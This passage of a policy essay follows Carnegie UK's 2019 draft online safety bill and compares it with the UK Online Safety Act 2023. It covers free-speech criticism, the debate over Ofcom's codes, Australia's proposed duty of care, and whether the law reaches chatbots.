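Carnegie UK Trust told the same committee that the pandemic had made the delay more harmful. It cited Internet Watch Foundation figures showing that the number of child abuse images taken down had fallen by 89% in a month. It was also concerned that ministers were narrowing their plans. The new Secretary of State had suggested that regulation might mainly make companies enforce their own terms and conditions, which Carnegie UK thought would leave it to the companies to reduce harm.

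Carnegie UK said Parliament could debate the regime soon through either pre-legislative scrutiny of a government bill or a second reading of McNally's. There is no sign that the second reading took place. The official record has no version of the bill later than the one introduced on 14 January 2020, and the bill lapsed when the session ended in April 2021.

On 12 May 2021 ministers published their own draft legislation, as they announced in UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill update* (2021). McNally had wanted this draft stage in December 2019, but it came almost 16 months after he introduced his bill and without the Ofcom report he had proposed to base it on.

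### What Ofcom did without the bill

Even before the announcement of 12 February 2020, Ofcom had listed online harms as one of five priorities in its proposed work plan for 2020–21, where it also promised to work with the government on new policies. Babbs took this as a possible sign that Ofcom had been told to expect a continuing role. The plan also shows that Ofcom could do some policy work under its existing powers, although advising ministers is a much more limited task than drafting codes for a new regime.

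The government confirmed Ofcom as the regulator in its full response of 15 December 2020, ten months after the provisional announcement. When peers discussed it the next day, Barran joined them in thanking Carnegie UK for its "important work", according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Harms Consultation* (2020).

Ofcom gained most of its practical experience from regulating video-sharing platforms. It could demand information from them about user safety, investigate whether they were taking appropriate measures, and impose fines or order changes, as Advanced Television's *Ofcom* reported. In the most serious cases it could suspend or restrict a service. Ofcom first outlined what it expected of these companies and a year later published 79 pages of guidance. According to VideoWeek, the guidance called for platforms to set clear rules on uploads, enforce them effectively, and give users an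 easy way to report harmful videos. Ofcom accepted that there was too much material to prevent every instance of harm.

This gave Ofcom good practice in enforcing a duty of care, because it had to judge a company's systems without expecting them to catch every bad video. But it covered only one kind of service and did not give Parliament draft codes for the wider regime.

Perrin thought that omission was still causing Parliament problems in May 2022, when he gave evidence to the MPs examining the Online Safety Bill. Alex Davies-Jones, a Labour MP, asked him about how much detail the government had left until after the bill became law, particularly on legal but harmful content. In the exchange, which Parallel Parliament (2022) reproduces, Perrin replied that Carnegie UK had foreseen the problem and that an Ofcom report under the McNally Bill would have helped to fill the gaps, but that the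 government "did not quite take the hint". He gave ministers some credit for listing priority criminal offences in the bill, but they had not yet said which harms to adults and children would receive priority. He argued that this left companies and victims uncertain and made the bill hard to scrutinise.

Perrin had helped design the McNally Bill, so he had an interest in saying it would have worked. An Ofcom report could have given MPs evidence about these harms in good time, but ministers could still have delayed deciding which ones to include in the law.

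## How later law compares with the draft Bill, 2020 to 2026

The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, almost four years after Carnegie UK published the draft Bill. Ministers kept the phrase "duty of care" but used it in the plural, because the Act has separate duties on illegal content, children's safety, fraudulent advertising and other matters rather than one duty covering every kind of harm (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Online Safety Act 2023 Explanatory Notes*, 2023).

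| | Draft Bill (2019) | Online Safety Act (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | One general duty to protect people from harm, so far as is reasonably practicable | Several duties, each with its own subject and conditions |
| Lawful content harmful to adults | Within the general duty | No duty to reduce it, but the largest platforms must give adults tools to avoid some of it |
| Harm to consumers | Fraud, scams and intellectual property crime | Fraud offences and, on the largest services, fraudulent adverts |
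| Threats to democracy | One of five listed harms | No general duty, though illegal foreign interference counts as priority illegal content |
| Ministers' power over codes | They receive a copy | They can direct Ofcom to change a draft for exceptional reasons, such as national security |
| Following a code | Ofcom takes it into account | The company counts as having met the duty |
| Monitoring | Ofcom cannot require general monitoring | Ofcom can require some services to use detection technology |
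| Super-complaints | From bodies Ofcom designates, with a reply in 90 days | From bodies that meet criteria in regulations made in 2025 |
| Maximum fine | £20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Length | 20 sections | 241 sections and 17 schedules |

The Act is longer than the draft Bill partly because it covers more. It also regulates search engines and pornography sites, and it creates new offences that users can commit, such as encouraging serious self-harm. The draft Bill did none of this, and its only new offence was destroying or falsifying evidence. The Act's maximum fines are much higher for large companies. A company with £5 billion of qualifying revenue could be fined up to £500 million under the Act, compared with £200 million under the draft Bill. For companies with revenue below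 £200 million, the Act's maximum is slightly lower than the draft Bill's.

Ministers had already chosen separate duties in their draft of May 2021. In *The Draft Online Safety Bill*, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2021) complained that the separate duties made the text hard to follow, and that ministers could make Ofcom bring its codes into line with government policy. The Act still lets ministers make Ofcom change its codes, but on narrower grounds. The paper also lists what the government had left out, including harm to elections and most financial fraud.

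Parliament filled the gap on fraud. In the *Government Response to the Report of the Joint Committee* (2022), ministers agreed to add a duty on fraudulent adverts but left other economic harms, including intellectual property infringement, to competition legislation. The gap on democracy mostly remained. The Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to protect "content of democratic importance" when they moderate. This duty helps keep political speech online but does not require platforms to reduce threats to an election.

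Protection for adults shrank as the Online Safety Bill progressed. By July 2022 the bill would only have required the largest platforms to tell users how they treated certain lawful but harmful material and to offer tools for avoiding it. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2022) pointed out in *Online Safety Bill and the "harmful but legal" debate* that a government amendment expressly allowed platforms to do nothing about the material itself. Later that year ministers dropped the duty to tell users how platforms treated this material, but kept the requirement to offer tools.

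### Objections to a duty of care for speech

Index on Censorship's *Right to Type* (2021) attacks both Woods and Perrin's original idea and the government's draft. The campaign group objected to applying a concept from workplace safety to speech. Woods and Perrin had compared a social network to a bar, but nobody fines a publican for failing to prevent offensive conversation.

Index on Censorship also thought harm was too subjective a test. A survey had found that 61% of adults reported a potentially harmful experience online in the past year, but this included experiences that were only "mildly annoying". Fines of up to 10% of turnover, or about $8.5 billion for Facebook, would give companies a strong commercial reason to remove lawful posts.

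Graham Smith, a London solicitor who edits a textbook on internet law, made the argument more precisely in *Harm Version 4.0* (2022). He called the duty on lawful but harmful content a duty of care "detached from its moorings". Safety law normally deals with physical injury, which an outsider can verify, but the online duty also covered psychological harm and made companies responsible for stopping users from harming each other. Smith asked whether blasphemy would count, since some believers would say that reading it caused them significant distress. If Parliament did not answer, Ofcom would have to. In his view, the White Paper's failure to define harm would have let Ofcom write "an alternative statute book" for online speech. The draft Bill did not define harm either, so the same objection applies to it.

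In *The Pocket Online Safety Bill*, Smith (2023) also questioned whether platforms create the risk at all, and argued that a service that does nothing to create a relevant risk should fall outside the law. The government's approach treated even a basic forum as dangerous because it let people speak in public. The draft Bill had no size threshold and took much the same approach, although a simple forum with few risks would have had to do little to comply.

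In *[Redacted]: This Article Categorised [Harmful] by the Government*, the legal academics Harbinja and Leiser (2022) welcomed ministers' decision to drop Carnegie UK's "unhelpful" general duty. They focused on how hard it is to prove that content causes harm. They cite research which found that only about 20% of men who committed brutal violence were interested in violent video games, compared with 70% of the general population, although people had blamed such games for several American school shootings. A platform with a duty to act on suspected risks might have removed recordings of the games for no good reason. A suspicion can seem reasonable for years and still be wrong, which is a serious problem for the precautionary principle on which Woods and Perrin had relied.

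But Harbinja and Leiser found the specific duties in the government's structure "even more unsatisfactory", because companies would have to sort speech into vague categories. Like Index on Censorship, they wanted the law to cover only illegal content.

That would not end over-removal either. Smith explained to MPs in *Online Safety Bill* (2022) that many offences depend on what a person intended or whether they had a reasonable excuse, and a platform usually cannot tell this from a post. The government's reviewer of terrorism law had warned that, if platforms ignored intention, the duty could catch someone who uploaded a photograph of Buckingham Palace. Smith thought platforms would often be guessing if they had to consider intention, and he was particularly worried about software that filters posts automatically. The draft Bill barred Ofcom from requiring general monitoring, so on this point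 it was probably safer for lawful speech than the Act, even though its duty was vaguer.

### The reply: regulate the system

Woods had addressed the free-speech objection in a paper on the duty of care and fundamental freedoms, dated December 2019, the same month as the draft Bill. Its point, as Woods, Perrin and Walsh summarised it in *The Online Safety Bill* (2021), was that regulating systems is less intrusive than concentrating on taking content down.

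Carnegie UK's *Submission to the House Select Committee on Social Media and Online Safety* (2022), written for an Australian parliamentary inquiry, cites Woods's paper and gives examples of what platforms could do besides deleting posts. A platform could stop promoting certain material, limit how many people can receive a forwarded message, or ask users whether they really want to send an abusive reply. People could still speak, and the platform would have more ways to balance one user's rights against another's.

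Carnegie UK also argued that a law based on types of content would miss harm that no single post causes. One post about self-harm may fall below the legal threshold, while a recommendation system that sends a person dozens of them does damage. Carnegie UK's 2021 analysis of the government's draft gave the example of a Twitter user who criticised Yorkshire Tea after the politician Rishi Sunak was photographed with its teabags. So many people shared the company's reply and tagged the user that messages swamped the user's account. A general duty would make the platform consider how its design produces such pile-ons. It would also cover new features that Parliament had not foreseen.

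This is a good reason to look beyond individual posts, but it does not fully resolve the critics' objections. Smith noted that safety by design can interfere with all content, "good and bad alike". A limit on forwarding slows an appeal for blood donors as much as a false rumour. A company also has to know which outcomes count as harm before it can design against them, and the draft Bill contained little guidance on that.

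### The November 2021 rewrite

Carnegie UK supplied a definition of harm in November 2021, when it rewrote the government's draft for the joint committee of MPs and peers examining it. The *Revised Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) defined harm as physical, psychological or economic harm to an individual, as well as harm to public safety, public health, national security, relations between social groups, and democratic debate or elections. It left out economic harm to companies, which the draft Bill had covered.

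The rewrite centred on a "foundation duty", which would require every service to take reasonable steps against "reasonably foreseeable harms arising through the operation of its service". Unlike the draft Bill, the rewrite put foreseeability into the duty itself. It also kept the government's stronger duties on illegal content and children. Carnegie UK had earlier proposed a general duty instead of specific ones, and now proposed one underneath them.

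Carnegie UK's *Simplifying and strengthening the draft Online Safety Bill* gives clause-by-clause reasons for rewriting the government's draft. Under that draft, a company had to know what risks it faced before it could tell which risk assessment applied. The rewrite required a single systematic and comprehensive assessment, so that a company could not choose to overlook a profitable risk. Parliament would list priority harms in a schedule, and ministers could change the list only on evidence from Ofcom and with Parliament's approval. Companies would also have to publish an assessment of their effect on free expression and privacy, partly to show whether they had gone too far in reducing risk.

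These changes addressed several weaknesses of the 2019 text, but the definition covered only types of harm. Carnegie UK left the level of harm to other parts of the bill, and the critics had worried mainly about where to set that level. Harbinja and Leiser counted "harm to democratic debate" among the new categories that could threaten political speech.

Six days before Carnegie UK published the rewrite, the Secretary of State, Nadine Dorries, told the joint committee that a general duty was unlikely because of advice from parliamentary lawyers. The committee was more sympathetic, and in December it recommended putting the bill's objectives first, including a requirement that companies identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks from their design. In *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*, Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021) were pleased that much of the detail matched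 what they had intended.

Ministers replied in March 2022 that they agreed with the objectives but would not base the law on them. They said an objectives-based law would give "unprecedented power to a regulator", leave companies unsure what to do and invite legal challenges that could delay the whole regime. The government accepted 66 of the committee's recommendations but kept the separate duties and the categories of service. Carnegie UK (2022) said the categories left a significant hole, because harm on fast-growing platforms could escape the stricter rules.

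Some of the rewrite has a counterpart in the final Act. Under section 1, the duties aim to make services "safe by design", with a higher standard of protection for children, and to protect free expression and privacy, all of which were in Carnegie UK's proposed objectives. But the section describes the purpose of the other duties without creating a general duty. When the bill finished its passage, Woods, Perrin and Walsh said in *It's (nearly) here* (2023) that their work with other groups had led to changes on fraud, violence against women, harms to children and ministers' powers, but they did not claim the foundation duty as one of those changes.

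### Are Ofcom's codes a checklist?

Ministers had argued that specific duties would give companies certainty, but much of that certainty comes from Ofcom's codes of practice. By 2025 some of the Act's supporters thought the codes had become too narrow.

Jeremy Wright, who signed off the White Paper as Secretary of State in 2019, opened a Commons debate on the Online Safety Act on 26 February 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025), he said that Ofcom seemed to believe it could act only on harm from individual pieces of bad content. He pointed to section 11 of the Act, which requires companies to consider how features such as autoplay affect children. A company that follows Ofcom's code is safe from a penalty, so he expected most companies to do only what the code listed.

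Wright was also concerned that Ofcom wanted evidence of a measure's success before recommending it. Only measures already in use have such evidence, so a code based on it would not raise safety above current best practice. Some platforms might even drop protections that the code did not mention.

The Act supports Wright's account of the codes. Under section 49, a company that takes the measures a code recommends for a duty counts as complying with that duty. It can choose other measures, but it must record them and may have to persuade Ofcom that they work. In 2022 the UK Government expected this freedom to encourage innovation. Wright argued that companies would rarely use it, because only following the code guaranteed that they would count as complying.

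The draft Bill gave no such guarantee, because Ofcom would only have taken a company's use of the codes into account. If Ofcom's code had said nothing about autoplay, a video service that knew autoplay was leading teenagers to self-harm videos would still have had to act. In the notes, however, Carnegie UK Trust described codes that had gone through Parliament as having "binding effect", which the clauses did not provide.

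The draft Bill's approach would probably have prevented the problem Wright described, but it would have left small firms less certain of whether they were complying. According to figures Smith quoted, the government estimated that the law would cover about 25,000 organisations, of which 20,200 were micro-businesses. Few of these can afford a lawyer to work out what a general duty requires, so a code that guarantees compliance is valuable to them. The case for withholding that guarantee is much stronger for a large platform that studies its users closely and can see new risks before Ofcom does. Ofcom could also reduce the problem under the present Act by writing broader codes.

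### Australia's digital duty of care

In its January 2022 submission to the Australian inquiry, Carnegie UK recommended adding a general duty to Australia's existing rules on particular kinds of content. It suggested that the regulator enforcing this duty would need to be more like the country's competition or broadcasting authority than its eSafety Commissioner. Carnegie UK also sent the draft Bill to the Australian government as a comparison.

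In 2026 Australia published a draft "digital duty of care", which requires companies to do only what is reasonably practicable. Carnegie UK's draft Bill had the same limit. The Australian drafters may have taken it from there or from Australian workplace safety law, which uses the same phrase. Critics have objected that the Australian draft omits risks to democracy, which Carnegie UK's draft included.

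### Chatbots and the claim to be future-proof

Carnegie UK said that a general duty would last because it did not depend on particular technologies. That was true of the harms the draft Bill covered, but less so of the services. Section 3 applied to a service that organises and displays "content provided by users" to the public or a selected audience. A stand-alone chatbot that gave someone dangerous advice would probably have fallen outside the duty, because the company's software produces the answer and only that person sees it. If the user posted the answer on a social network, the network would have had to deal with it, since users did not need to have created what they shared. A chatbot built into a social network might also have been covered, as part of how that service operates. The Online Safety Act as passed in 2023 has a similar gap. It covers search engines, services that publish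 their own pornography, and services where users can encounter other users' content, so a chatbot that does none of these things is outside it. Carnegie UK's 2021 rewrite would have helped a little, because its foundation duty included search engines and could have reached answers they generate themselves. Carnegie UK had noted that search engines were starting to offer more than a list of links. To cover other chatbots, Parliament would have had to change the definition of a regulated service, however broad the duty was.
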